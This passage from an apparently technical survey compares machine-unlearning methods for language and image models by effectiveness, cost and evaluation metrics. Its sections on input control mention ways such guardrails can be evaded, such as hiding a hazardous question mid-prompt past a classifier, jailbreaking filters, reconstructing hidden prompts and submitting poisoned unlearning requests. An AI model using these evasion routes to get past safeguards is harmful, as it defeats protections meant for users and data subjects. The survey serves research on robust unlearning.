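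For their main test, Guo and colleagues used athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. They trained probes, simple classifiers that predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations, and selected the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose sharply. They then trained only those layers so that the model would give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they trained parts chosen by causal tracing, random parts with the same number of weights, and the whole model. The results below are averages over three models with seven to nine billion parameters.

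When the questions were changed to multiple choice, only the edits to the lookup layers still worked well. They beat the alternatives by more than 40% in how often the model chose the new answer. Guo and colleagues also tested relearning by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and asking about the other half. Models edited in the parts chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information, compared with about 20% for those edited in the lookup layers. Since the retraining never mentioned the other half, the model must have kept their sports in some form.

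Probes on the edited models support the same conclusion. After edits guided by causal tracing, probes could still recover the true sport from the early layers almost perfectly, but they were much less accurate after edits to the lookup layers. This is weaker evidence than the relearning result, because Guo and colleagues had used the same kind of probe to choose the lookup layers.

The relearning result comes from this one task. When the model had to change the sport of every basketball player, for example, retraining on half of them also encouraged the model to answer "basketball" for the rest, so the test could not distinguish between the methods. With a more varied set of facts, retraining did not restore the forgotten facts, whichever parts of the model had been edited. Finding the lookup layers also requires manual analysis, and the probe method works only when the answers fall into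 a few categories. For the varied facts, Guo and colleagues had to trace the paths between individual parts of the model instead.

The two papers conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hase and colleagues show that an engineer can make a model give a new answer without knowing where it stores the old one, and Guo and colleagues show that the location of the edit can affect whether the old answer survives. An engineer who only needs to suppress an answer can therefore choose layers by trial and error, but removing it may depend on finding the right mechanism.

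Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, found that a model can return to its old answer after an edit to its early MLP layers. They changed Llama 3's answer about the American president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The model gave the new answer to a plain question, but returned to Biden when "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" came before it. On test cases selected because they were open to such reversals, a Wikipedia summary of the old answer brought it back 55% of the time after ROME, 53% after MEMIT and 73% after AlphaEdit. Xie and colleagues traced the reversals to attention heads in later layers, which the edits had not changed. However, all these prompts name the old answer, so the model may sometimes be copying it from the prompt instead of recalling it.

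A later method, from *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026), chooses layers with gradients instead of tracing. It divides the size of each layer's gradient on the forget set by its size on the retain set. Training starts with the few layers that have the highest ratios and adds more only if memorization is still too high. On a Llama model with one billion parameters, combining this selection with gradient ascent lowered memorization from 4.24 to 2.96 on a ten-point scale and raised utility from 2.07 to 2.42. The original model's utility was 2.90.

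The layers with high ratios also gave a better balance than early layers alone or a much larger set. This supports choosing layers by their effect on both sets, although comparing them with a random selection of the same size would be a stricter test. Ranjan and colleagues expected concentrated changes to survive quantization better than small changes spread over the whole model. After 4-bit quantization, their full method had a lower memorization score than NPO (2.44 compared with 3.68), but its score had nearly doubled from 1.24.

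## Input control: leaving the weights alone and changing what reaches them

Input control leaves the weights unchanged, so there is no edit for quantization to undo. Its methods range from a single written instruction to trained components placed in front of the model.

### An instruction in the prompt

The simplest form of input control is an instruction that the provider puts before every user's question. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) wrote one for Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter task, telling the model to answer as if it had never known the books and not to mention having unlearned anything.

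On the same 300 prompts, the instruction halved the familiarity score of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. The instruction worked better on the 13-billion-parameter version than those 20 steps did on the smaller model. GPT-4 did best, by refusing to answer questions about Harry Potter. Larger models seem to follow such an instruction better, but we can't tell from this comparison whether it would beat fine-tuning on the same large model.

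The instruction also accompanies questions unrelated to the target. On HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 0.577 to 0.189, worse than guessing among the four options. Fine-tuning had hardly lowered it. Scores on two other tests hardly changed, and Thaker and colleagues suspect that the model is very sensitive to how a question is worded. On TOFU, a similar instruction had no effect on the model's answers.

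### In-context unlearning

Language models can pick up a pattern from a few examples in the prompt. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, use this ability to counteract particular training examples. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model to rate people's credit, and the training data included Alice's record with the label "Positive". To make the model forget the record, the program builds each prompt in three steps:

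1. It starts with Alice's record and a different label, such as "Neutral".
2. It adds between two and six other training examples with their correct labels.
3. It ends with the user's query.

The altered label lowers the model's confidence about Alice's record, and the correct examples keep the model from overcorrecting. With only two correct examples, the model overcorrected so much that the result was worse than doing nothing. The method also worked less well when the prompt gave Alice's true label or altered the label of a random record instead of hers.

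The model should treat Alice's record like one that was not in its training data, a goal Triantafillou and colleagues call untraining. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this with an attack that uses the model's confidence to distinguish forgotten examples from unseen ones. They set the attack to wrongly flag 1% of unseen examples as forgotten, so after perfect unlearning it should also flag only 1% of the forgotten ones. On a 1.1-billion-parameter model, in-context unlearning did better than gradient ascent in 14 of 16 comparisons, covering requests to forget between one and 20 examples.

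Gradient ascent kept higher test accuracy for small requests but lost much of it at 20 examples. In-context unlearning worked less well on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Forgetting ten examples cut the attack's success rate from 2.47% to 1.40%, but also cut the model's accuracy from 72.2% to 60.3%.

Each forgotten example takes up space in every prompt, and Pawelczyk and colleagues consider large deletion requests infeasible with the current design. They also warn that attackers can sometimes reconstruct a hidden prompt, which here would contain the forgotten records. The method is poorly suited to privacy requests because the provider has to keep Alice's record and send it to the model with every query.

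### A classifier and corrupted embeddings

A classifier lets the provider leave unrelated prompts unchanged. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ECO, which trains a small language model to estimate the probability $p$ that a prompt concerns the target. If $p$ is below a threshold $\tau$, the main model receives the original prompt. Otherwise, the program corrupts the prompt's embeddings, for example by adding random noise to the first number in each token's vector, and the main model answers the corrupted version.

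The provider could simply return a refusal, but a model that had never seen the target would rarely refuse. ECO instead adjusts the strength of the corruption, $\sigma$, until the model's answers score about as well as such a model's would. On a multiple-choice test with four options, that means 25%. If $d(\sigma)$ is the gap between the actual and the desired score, each step tries a slightly stronger and a slightly weaker corruption and moves towards the better one:

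$$\sigma \leftarrow \sigma - \eta\,\frac{d(\sigma+\mu) - d(\sigma-\mu)}{2\mu}$$

Here $\mu$ is the size of the trial change and $\eta$ is the step size. The calculation uses only the model's outputs, so it needs no gradients through the model.

Suppose a provider must make a model forget Stephen King and sets $\tau$ to 0.5. A user asks "Where was Stephen King born?" and the classifier gives a probability of 0.97, which is above $\tau$. The program therefore corrupts the embeddings, and the model names another place or gives a vague reply.

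Another user asks "Where was the author of *Carrie* born?" The question doesn't contain King's name, so the classifier gives it a probability of only 0.2. The question reaches the model intact, and the user gets the answer "Portland, Maine". A third user asks where the tennis player Billie Jean King was born. The surname raises the probability to 0.6, so the program corrupts a harmless question, and the user may get a false answer with no sign that anything was blocked.

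Changing the threshold can't fix both errors. At 0.2 the classifier would catch the paraphrase but still block the tennis question, and above 0.6 it would let both through. The provider needs a classifier that separates the two questions better.

When the classifier works, ECO has almost no side effects. Liu, Wang and colleagues tested it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. The scores below are the percentage of questions that Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, answered correctly. "Instruction" means a prompt telling the model not to answer such questions correctly.

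| Method | Biology | Chemistry | Cybersecurity | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.2 | 48.3 | 43.1 | 58.9 |
| Instruction | 63.2 | 43.6 | 44.0 | 57.8 |
| RMU | 29.7 | 47.1 | 28.1 | 57.5 |
| ECO | 24.7 | 26.5 | 24.4 | 58.9 |

With the corruption strength found for Zephyr, ECO kept results close to guessing on 100 models, the largest with 236 billion parameters. ECO also separated neighbouring subjects better than RMU, the method that scrambles internal activations. When the task was to forget economics, law and physics, RMU lowered accuracy in jurisprudence from 74.1% to 37.0%, while ECO left it unchanged.

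These results depend on test questions that resemble the classifier's training data. On TOFU, the classifier made no errors, but it had trained on the very questions it was supposed to catch, so the result doesn't show how it would handle a paraphrase. Liu, Wang and colleagues also report errors on a harder, out-of-distribution version of the hazardous-knowledge task, using three rules for flagging a prompt:

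| Rule for flagging a prompt | Hazardous prompts missed | Permitted prompts from the retain set flagged | General prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability above one half | 26.8% | 8.4% | 18.5% |
| Threshold tuned on separate data | 27.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| Flag every uncertain case | 12.5% | 10.2% | 8.4% |

Flagging uncertain cases more than halves the misses compared with the tuned threshold, but blocks far more harmless prompts. Of the three rules, even the one that catches the most hazardous prompts misses one in eight. An attacker may also be able to hide a question in the middle of a long prompt, because the classifier reads only the beginning or end by default. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest checking long prompts section by section and blocking the whole prompt if any section looks hazardous.

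### Soft prompts and retrieval stores

A soft prompt replaces a written instruction with a few trained vectors that go in front of the user's text. The vectors need not correspond to any words. Bhaila, Van and Wu (2024), in *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, introduce SPUL, which trains these vectors with the loss

$$L = L_f + \alpha L_r + \beta L_{\text{KL}}$$

while the model's own weights stay fixed. The forget term $L_f$ rewards a generic answer such as "unknown" on the forget set. The retain term $L_r$ rewards correct answers on the retain set, and $L_{\text{KL}}$ keeps the answers there close to those the model gives without the soft prompt. This is the same design as fine-tuning with a retain set, applied to 1.19 million trained numbers instead of Llama 2's 6.74 billion. Training needs gradients through the model, so a customer who can only send queries to someone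 else's model can't use it.

Bhaila and colleagues compared SPUL with gradient difference, the strongest of their four fine-tuning baselines. In the film-review test, the model had to forget reviews that mentioned certain people. In the Yelp test, it had to forget groups of similar reviews. The last test combined hazardous biology questions with ordinary science questions.

| Task | SPUL: forget (%) | SPUL: retain (%) | Gradient difference: forget (%) | Gradient difference: retain (%) |
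|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 13.0 | 99.2 | 13.8 | 97.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 55.0 | 89.7 | 79.7 | 99.2 |
| Science questions | 5.4 | 99.4 | 27.2 | 99.4 |

Very low accuracy on the forget set is a poor match for a model that never saw the data, though Bhaila and colleagues treat lower accuracy as better. Before unlearning, their model correctly judged 96% of new film reviews about the same people. A model retrained without the forgotten reviews would probably judge most of them correctly too, and it could get one in four of the science questions right by guessing. SPUL scores lower because it makes the model recognize the forget set and answer "unknown", much as preference optimization can train a model to refuse. Bhaila and colleagues have not tested SPUL against jailbreaks or on open-ended text generation.

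Many systems also search a store of documents and paste relevant passages into the prompt. If a passage in that store is the only source for someone's address, deleting the passage removes the address. The deletion does not affect anything the model memorized in training, and the operator still has to find other copies and paraphrases in the store. Users can also supply the information themselves, a problem that Gray and Smith (2025) raise for retrained models in *Technologist Roundtable*, a summary of a meeting between researchers and data protection regulators.

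### Negative prompts and embedding projection

A negative prompt $n$ takes the place of the empty prompt when the sampler exaggerates the effect of the user's prompt $c$:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon(z_t, n, t) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t, c, t) - \epsilon(z_t, n, t)], \qquad \alpha > 1$$

With "Kelly McKernan" as the negative prompt $n$, each step moves the picture towards the user's prompt and away from her style. A fixed negative prompt applies to every picture, including those that would never have resembled her work.

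Embedding projection changes the user's prompt instead, and only where it relates to the target. *SAFREE* (2024) masks the tokens of a prompt in turn to find those that bring it close to an unwanted concept. If $P_C$ projects a vector onto the directions that represent the concept, and $P_I$ projects onto the space of the original prompt, each of those tokens' embeddings $e$ becomes

$$e' = P_I\,(I - P_C)\,e$$

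The inner step removes the part of the vector that points towards the concept, and the outer step keeps the result within the range of the original prompt. *InGuard* (2026) refines this approach by predicting which kinds of risk a prompt carries and measuring how much each token contributes. It then changes tokens by different amounts.

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Surgery*, object to editing single tokens. The text encoder mixes information between tokens, so traces of "Van Gogh" can remain in the vectors for "a field" after an edit to the name. Their method subtracts the concept from the embedding of the whole prompt:

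$$e' = e - \rho\,(e_{\text{erase}} - e_{\text{empty}})$$

Here $e_{\text{erase}}$ is the embedding of the target's name and $e_{\text{empty}}$ that of an empty prompt. Their difference is the direction the name adds, and $\rho$ estimates how strongly the prompt contains it. To calculate $\rho$, the program measures the cosine similarity $s$ between the prompt and that direction, then applies

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s-\beta)/\gamma}}$$

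For example, with a threshold $\beta$ of 0.3 and $\gamma = 0.05$, a similarity of 0.45 gives $\rho \approx 0.95$ and almost the full subtraction, while a similarity of 0.15 gives $\rho \approx 0.05$ and leaves the prompt nearly unchanged. This makes $\rho$ a soft version of ECO's classifier.

Subtracting related concepts separately would remove too much. "Gull" and "sparrow" both contain the general idea of a bird, so two subtractions would remove that idea twice. Xiong and colleagues instead encode all the targets found in the prompt as one phrase and subtract its direction once.

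They report more complete erasure and less damage than strong weight-changing methods across objects, styles, celebrities and explicit content. In the explicit-content test, only one detection remained. However, *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) reports weaknesses on prompts that contain several objects and on prompts that refer to the target indirectly.

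When the target was "mammal", the prompt "a poodle running in the park" still produced a poodle, because the similarity score did not capture the connection between the two words. The question about the author of *Carrie* is the text equivalent. The subtraction can also attach a colour to the wrong object. With "car" removed, for example, the prompt "a blue car next to a dog" could produce a blue dog. On one measure, this leakage was more than twice that of the baselines that change the weights.

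Dai and colleagues look up the prompt's words in WordNet, a database that records, for example, that a poodle is a kind of mammal. Another rule keeps "baseball bat" from counting as an animal. Their method also adjusts the text embeddings during the early denoising steps to keep colours attached to the right objects. It reduced their benchmark's average score for indirect references that escape erasure from 29.54 to 10.02, and it roughly halved the leakage between pairs of objects. Names of styles and brands are often missing from WordNet, in which case the method uses similarity instead.

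Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) argue in *TEA* that methods that edit embeddings during generation remain vulnerable to hostile prompts and add overhead to every query. They fine-tune the text encoder instead, so that a prompt about a topless woman in a garden gets nearly the same representation as one about a woman in a summer dress. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, attacks succeeded less often against TEA than against any other method they compared. TEA doesn't need to check each prompt for the target, but it changes the weights, so its success is evidence for fine-tuning rather than input control.

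### Safe Latent Diffusion

An image model can also draw a target that is no longer in the prompt's embedding, because the network associates the target with the rest of the scene. In Xiong and colleagues' optional remedy, a detector checks the finished image. If the target is still there, the program generates the image again with a stronger subtraction.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) leaves the user's prompt unchanged and adds a separate text describing inappropriate content. At each denoising step, the model also predicts the noise for that text, and the sampler uses this prediction to steer the unfinished image away from the content. The method leaves the weights alone, as input control does, but it belongs with inference guidance because it changes the sampling calculation.

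A negative prompt has a similar effect but uses the sampler's existing formula, so the operator only has to supply different text. *SAFREE* also goes beyond changing the input, since it combines its projection with adjustments during denoising.

### Does input control count as unlearning?

One objection to input control is that the model has forgotten nothing. In their survey, Liu and colleagues say that in-context unlearning can be incomplete because the underlying knowledge remains intact. Gray and Smith report that experts disagree about what counts as unlearning. The stricter definition covers retraining and changes to the weights, while the broader one also includes filters that suppress outputs. At least one participant argued that what a model stores matters regardless of what it normally outputs, since users can jailbreak the filters.

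Thaker and colleagues reply that a provider who controls access to the model may only need to change its output. Users of such a service never see the weights, and the standard benchmarks test only what the model writes. Fine-tuning can also leave knowledge that users can recover, so changing the weights doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone. If the provider has already published the original weights, no unlearning method can remove the data from those copies.

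This reply is convincing for ordinary users, but controlling access isn't enough if some users are hostile. Thaker and colleagues assume that users ask normal questions and don't try to defeat the guardrail. Liu, Wang and colleagues likewise say that ECO does not address motivated attackers who try to compromise the classifier or the model.

Whether a filter is enough also depends on the purpose of the request. A filter can stop a chatbot from reciting a newspaper article, but the company still benefits from having trained on it, and Gray and Smith stress that suppression is no substitute when the request is meant to end that benefit. Even so, the experts at their July 2025 meeting agreed that developers mostly used suppression filters and did not yet routinely retrain models or change their weights for unlearning.

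In *OpenUnlearning*, a shared framework for testing unlearning methods, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) call detecting and obscuring sensitive prompts "not practically scalable" as unlearning requests accumulate, and consider removal from the weights of greater interest. They don't test the claim about scalability, but Thaker and colleagues' experiments on TOFU provide some evidence. The filter in those experiments checked the model's answers instead of the incoming questions, but it also had to recognize a growing list of people.

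When Llama 2 checked each answer against a list of authors to be forgotten, it let through 75% of the correct answers about other authors when the list had two names, but only 10% with ten names and 21% with 20. GPT-4 let through more than 99% at all three list lengths. A small classifier trained on top of Llama 2 let through 99%, 99% and 93%. The effect of a longer list therefore depends heavily on the filter, and 20 names are far too few to predict performance with thousands of requests. Changing the weights doesn't avoid the problem, since the damage from gradient ascent also builds up over successive requests.

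## What each category costs to run

For a provider, unlearning can require one-off computation, memory for that computation, data preparation, extra work on every later query, and extra work for each further unlearning request. A method that requires little of one of these can require a lot of another.

The number of parameters a method updates does not determine any of the five resource requirements. UCE rewrites whole cross-attention matrices in seconds. An adapter, a small added module, may have less than 1% as many parameters as the model, but training it still takes many steps, and each step runs the text through the entire model and passes the error signal back.

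### An estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two on the way forward and four on the way back. Suppose that an engineer has 160,000 tokens of text to forget and as many to retain, and trains for ten epochs. The model then processes 3.2 million tokens, which takes roughly

$$6 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times (3.2 \times 10^6) \approx 1.5 \times 10^{17}$$

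operations. The alternative is a 200-token instruction in front of every query. Reading it requires only the forward pass:

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 200 = 3.2 \times 10^{12}$$

The two costs are equal at about 48,000 queries. An internal tool that answers 130 questions a day would take a year to reach that number, while a popular chatbot might reach it within minutes.

If the same instruction opens every prompt, the server can process it once and cache the keys and values that the attention layers computed from it. Each new token must still attend to 200 extra positions. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, that adds about $10^8$ operations per token, or $3 \times 10^{10}$ for a question and answer totaling 300 tokens. This is about 1% of the computation the instruction adds without caching, and it raises the break-even point to nearly five million queries. Caching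 helps much less if the added text changes from one query to the next.

Training an adapter saves less computation than its small size suggests. The backward pass skips the gradients for the frozen weights but must still propagate the error through them, so the total falls from about six operations per parameter to four.

The saving in memory from using an adapter is much larger. Full training needs about 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimizer, which keeps a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages. For 8 billion parameters that is 128 GB, more than one 80 GB GPU can hold, before counting activations. With an adapter, the frozen weights take 16 GB and the rest of the training state is small.

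NPO also needs the original model as a reference, which adds about 16 GB. The engineer can avoid this by computing the original model's probability for each forget answer once and storing that one number. A KL penalty on the retain set is harder to precompute because it compares whole distributions. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, the distributions for 160,000 retain tokens would fill 41 GB. Training an adapter removes the need for a second model or stored probabilities, since switching the adapter off restores the original model.

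### Measured costs for image models

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *UNLEARNCANVAS*, measured nine methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using a single RTX A6000 GPU. Six of them show how little the costs follow update scope:

| Method | What it changes | Time (s) | Memory (GB) | Storage (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | Cross-attention layers, by training | 6,163 | 17.8 | 4.3 |
| Anchor-based erasure | Part of the model, by training | 734 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
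| SalUn | Weights selected in advance, by training | 667 | 30.8 | 4.0 |
| UCE | Cross-attention matrices, by formula | 434 | 5.1 | 1.7 |
| SPM | A small adapter | 29,700 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| SEOT | The prompt's embedding | 95 | 7.3 | 0.0 |

SPM needed almost no storage and little memory, but it took more than eight hours, nearly five times as long as ESD. SalUn updates only selected weights but used more memory than ESD.

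These times are now mainly of historical interest, and later measurements differ widely. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues ran UCE on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with an Nvidia 3090 in 7.2 seconds, compared with the earlier 434. Their own double-projection method took 7.4 seconds and ESD took 11.2 minutes. Farashah and colleagues report about 2 seconds for UCE, 0.7 hours for ESD and 1.2 hours for SPM, but they specify the hardware, one A100, only for their own method. None of the three papers explains the gap. Some of it may come from differences in what was timed, such as whether loading the model was included. The ranking is more reliable than the times, since UCE is faster than ESD in all three comparisons.

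Running times within a category can vary widely, even on the same machine. ConceptPrune, which finds the relevant neurons before removing them, took 6.2 minutes on the 3090, about 50 times as long as UCE. AGE, an adversarial erasure method, took 91.4 minutes. Among methods that fine-tune the text encoder, AdvUnlearn took 15 hours and TEA about five seconds. AdvUnlearn searches for adversarial prompts throughout training, whereas TEA trains for two epochs on 250 pairs of prompts.

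### Measured costs for language models

Di Gennaro and colleagues timed seven methods on a single H100 with seven-billion-parameter models. The times are in seconds:

| Method | TOFU | MUSE News | MUSE Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 307 | 183 | 290 |
| Gradient difference | 907 | 2,518 | 572 |
| NPO | 856 | 228 | 355 |
| NPO with KL penalty | 983 | 4,063 | 2,570 |
| SimNPO | 542 | 1,878 | 2,648 |
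| RMU | 305 | 1,076 | 1,478 |
| MASC | 88 | 139 | 65 |

Some of the fastest runs, using gradient ascent and plain NPO, produced unusable models because they reduced retained knowledge to zero on both MUSE datasets. Adding a KL penalty to NPO preserved much of that knowledge, but the run on the news articles took 18 times as long, due to longer training schedules as well as the penalty. RMU trains only a few layers, yet it took five to six times as long as gradient ascent on the MUSE datasets.

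MASC was fastest on all three datasets. It trains an adapter and has its own stopping rule, so the comparison does not show how much time each one saved. Since an adapter should cut computation by only about a third, most of MASC's speed advantage over methods that took ten times as long probably comes from stopping early.

Without such a rule, an engineer also has to save and test several versions of the model, and the table leaves out the storage and time this takes. Ten saved versions of the 8-billion-parameter model would take up about 160 GB, and testing them could take longer than the training. Settings such as the learning rate need similar trials. Zhang, Fan and colleagues tuned SalUn with a grid search, and at 667 seconds per run, a grid of 20 settings would take almost four hours.

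### Preparing the data

ESD and UCE need little more than the target's name. TEA's training takes seconds, but GPT-5.3 Instant first had to write 50 explicit prompts and five harmless counterparts for each. Most other fine-tuning methods require someone to assemble a forget set and a retain set.

Preference optimization can need the most preparation of the four categories or very little, depending on the method. NPO uses the forget set unchanged, while AltPO needs five alternative answers per question, or 2,000 false answers for the 10% TOFU task, and DUO has to generate and check pairs of pictures. Locate-then-edit methods can require extra human analysis, as with Guo and colleagues' lookup layers.

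An instruction takes minutes to write, but a classifier needs labelled examples of what to block and what to let through. Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, could not train their baseline classifier for WMDP, a hazardous-knowledge benchmark, because WMDP has no labelled retain set. Their own method uses only the forget set. It clusters similar examples, has a language model write a readable refusal rule for each cluster, and discards the examples.

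### The cost of every later query

A model runs as fast as before after its weights are changed or an adapter is merged into them. Some methods keep the adapter separate so that it acts only when needed, which slows generation. Farashah and colleagues report that SPM adds about 5% to the time per image, while GLoCE, which adds a gated module for each target, adds about 20%. SAFREE needs no training, but its changes to the prompt and the denoising steps add about 50%.

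If a picture normally takes two seconds to generate, SAFREE adds one second. Its total added time would then match ESD's 0.7 hours of training after about 2,500 pictures, AdvUnlearn's 15 hours after 54,000, and TEA's five seconds after five. This estimate assumes all the times were measured on the same hardware.

For text, a quick first check can reduce the time a filter takes. ICCU compares the query's embedding with the centres of stored clusters, and a language model reads a cluster's rules only if the query is close to its centre. With Llama 3 8B, the filter took 45 milliseconds on general questions and 116 to 204 on hazardous ones. Without the first check, general questions took 139 milliseconds, and the filter wrongly refused 27.4% of them instead of 3.1%.

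A query that passes both checks still needs a second call to the language model to answer it. Pan and Wang also tested a version that makes the decision and writes the answer in one call. On Qwen3-14B, another openly released model, the one-call version refused 91.1% of hazardous biology questions, compared with 96.0% for the two-call version.

### Repeated requests

A provider who changes the weights can handle a new request by returning to the original model and unlearning the data from every request so far. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, describes this as avoiding sequential unlearning altogether. The provider must keep all the data that people have asked it to forget, and process more of it with each request. If 20 requests of equal size arrive one by one, the provider processes one batch of data for the first, two for the second and 20 for the last, for a total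 of 210 batches, compared with 20 if it processed each batch only once.

The second way is to apply each new request to the latest version of the model. This takes less compute, but the edits can interfere with each other. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared unlearning tasks run in sequence with the same tasks run independently. At a similar level of forgetting, the model lost more utility when the tasks ran in sequence, and the loss per task grew as the sequence went on. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) reports that training on the retain set for a new request can also bring back content removed by an earlier one. Its remedy restricts each update so that earlier unlearning stays largely intact.

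Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *FIT to Forget* that gradient ascent made Llama 3 8B rapidly lose knowledge it was meant to keep, within 25 requests. They attribute part of this to overlap between requests, since each deletion containing the same common words lowers the probabilities of those words again. Their method, FIT, skips passages that closely resemble earlier ones, unless leaving a passage out would noticeably change the loss. That exception matters because "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" look almost the same but identify different people. FIT also chooses a gentler or harsher unlearning loss for each request and updates only the most relevant layers. In tests of up to 300 requests, it preserved general abilities well.

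This protection requires extra computation because FIT ranks the layers by disabling them one at a time and measuring the effect on the loss. In a model with 32 layers, doing this for all of a request's text would take about as much computation as 11 epochs of training.

Protecting retained knowledge can also weaken forgetting. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) applied SimNPO to four successive requests from MUSE News, and the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.475 after the first to 0.298 after the fourth. With an added loss that separates the representations of forgotten and retained text, it fell only from 0.423 to 0.410, but the forgetting score also dropped, from 0.839 to 0.604. With a weaker version of the added loss, the retained-knowledge score fell to 0.061, lower than without the loss.

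Image models also lose other abilities as removal requests accumulate. When Zhang, Fan and colleagues used ESD to remove six artistic styles in sequence, recognition of the retained styles and objects fell from 77% after the first request to 13% after the sixth. The first style also began to return, appearing in 25% of the images prompted for it. UCE kept all six styles suppressed, but recognition of the retained styles and objects fell from 81% to 29% at the second request and ended at 11%. Even SPM, which uses separate adapters, fell from 72% to 51%.

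UCE uses a closed formula, so an engineer can keep the original matrices and quickly reapply the edit to the full list of names each time. There is still a limit to how much it can erase from one model, because image quality collapsed when Gandikota and colleagues erased 500 artists together.

Filters leave the weights intact, but their instructions accumulate in the prompt. If each unlearning request adds 200 tokens, 50 requests add 10,000 tokens to every prompt. ICCU avoids this by retrieving only the rules closest to the query. After 20 successive TOFU requests, it still refused questions covered by the earlier requests at almost the same rate, and it rarely refused permitted questions. These results are much better than those of Thaker and colleagues' Llama 2 filter, though 20 requests is again a small test.

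Stored rules are also easy to withdraw. If a rights holder later grants a licence, the provider can delete the relevant rules, whereas undoing one edit among many in the weights may mean starting again from the original model. *RASteer* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument for steering, a form of inference guidance that adjusts an image model's activations during generation. The program calculates a direction for each target once and can then switch it on or off, but it must apply every active direction each time it generates a picture.

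Providers may also have to vet unlearning requests. *SoK* warns that someone could submit poisoned data to damage the model, and Xu and colleagues consider attackers who send enough requests to make it collapse.

| Category | One-off computation | Memory | Data preparation | Each later query | Each further request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Seconds to many hours | High if all weights train, much lower with an adapter | From a single name to full forget and retain sets | Nothing extra once the change is in the weights | Another training run, with growing damage or a growing list |
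| Preference optimization | Similar to fine-tuning, plus the reference calculations | As for fine-tuning, plus a reference model or stored probabilities | Little for NPO, a lot for methods that need pairs | Nothing extra once the change is in the weights | As for fine-tuning, often with new pairs |
| Locate-then-edit | Seconds with a formula, longer if the method searches or trains | Low with a formula, sometimes high with training | Names or facts and a preservation list, sometimes human analysis | Nothing extra | Cheap to repeat with a formula, but successive edits interfere |
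| Input control | None for an instruction, some for a classifier or soft prompt | Little beyond running the model, more to train a soft prompt | From one instruction to labelled examples | Extra tokens, a filter check or slower image generation | A new rule or a retrained filter, with more to store and search |

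## Testing whether the target is gone, and whether it stays gone

Most tests of unlearning score a model's answers to questions about the target. A low score may mean the target is gone, but a model also scores low if it refuses, writes nonsense, or fails only on questions worded like its training data. Dorna and colleagues cite an experiment by Doshi and Stickland in which paraphrasing the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold.

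Scores can also be misleadingly high. Many papers use ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with the true one. If the true answer is "The author was born in Seoul" and the model writes "The author was born in Lima", five of the six words match, although the one fact being tested is wrong.

### Testing the metrics

For their OpenUnlearning framework, Dorna and colleagues tested the metrics on models whose knowledge they had controlled. They trained 60 versions of a Llama model with one billion parameters on TOFU, the benchmark of fictitious authors. They trained half of the models on the 400 questions and answers in the forget set, either in their original form, as paraphrases or as long biographies. They trained the other half without these facts, some only on the remaining authors and others also on wrong answers or biographies of celebrities. This variety makes it harder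 for a metric to succeed by picking up a particular phrasing.

A metric's faithfulness is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen model with the knowledge above a randomly chosen model without it. A useless metric would get 0.5 and a perfect one 1. ROUGE got 0.79, so it puts about one pair in five in the wrong order.

Robustness measures whether a low score still holds after someone alters the model. For this test they used about 400 models from eight unlearning methods, leaving out those that had lost more than 20% of their utility or that still seemed to know the target. If $m$ is the score before quantization and $m'$ the score after it, robustness to quantization is

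$$Q = \min\left(\frac{m}{m'},\, 1\right)$$

For relearning, they trained each unlearned model on the forget set again and did the same with a model that had never seen it. If $\Delta_{\text{unl}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$ are the resulting rises in score, then

$$R = \min\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{ret}}}{\Delta_{\text{unl}}},\, 1\right)$$

Suppose the unlearned model gains 0.4 and the other model only 0.2. Then $R$ is 0.5, which suggests that the unlearned model still had knowledge that the metric had not detected.

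| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Words shared with the true answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Extraction strength | How little of the answer the model needs before it can complete the rest | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Truth ratio | Preference for the true answer over an altered one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | Whether the model's confidence reveals that it trained on the text | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

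Extraction strength did best overall. If a model can finish a 20-token answer correctly from the first five tokens, its extraction strength is 0.75. ROUGE was stable under quantization, but its relearning score of 0.48 means unlearned models typically regained the target about twice as fast as a model learning it for the first time.

### Ranking eight methods

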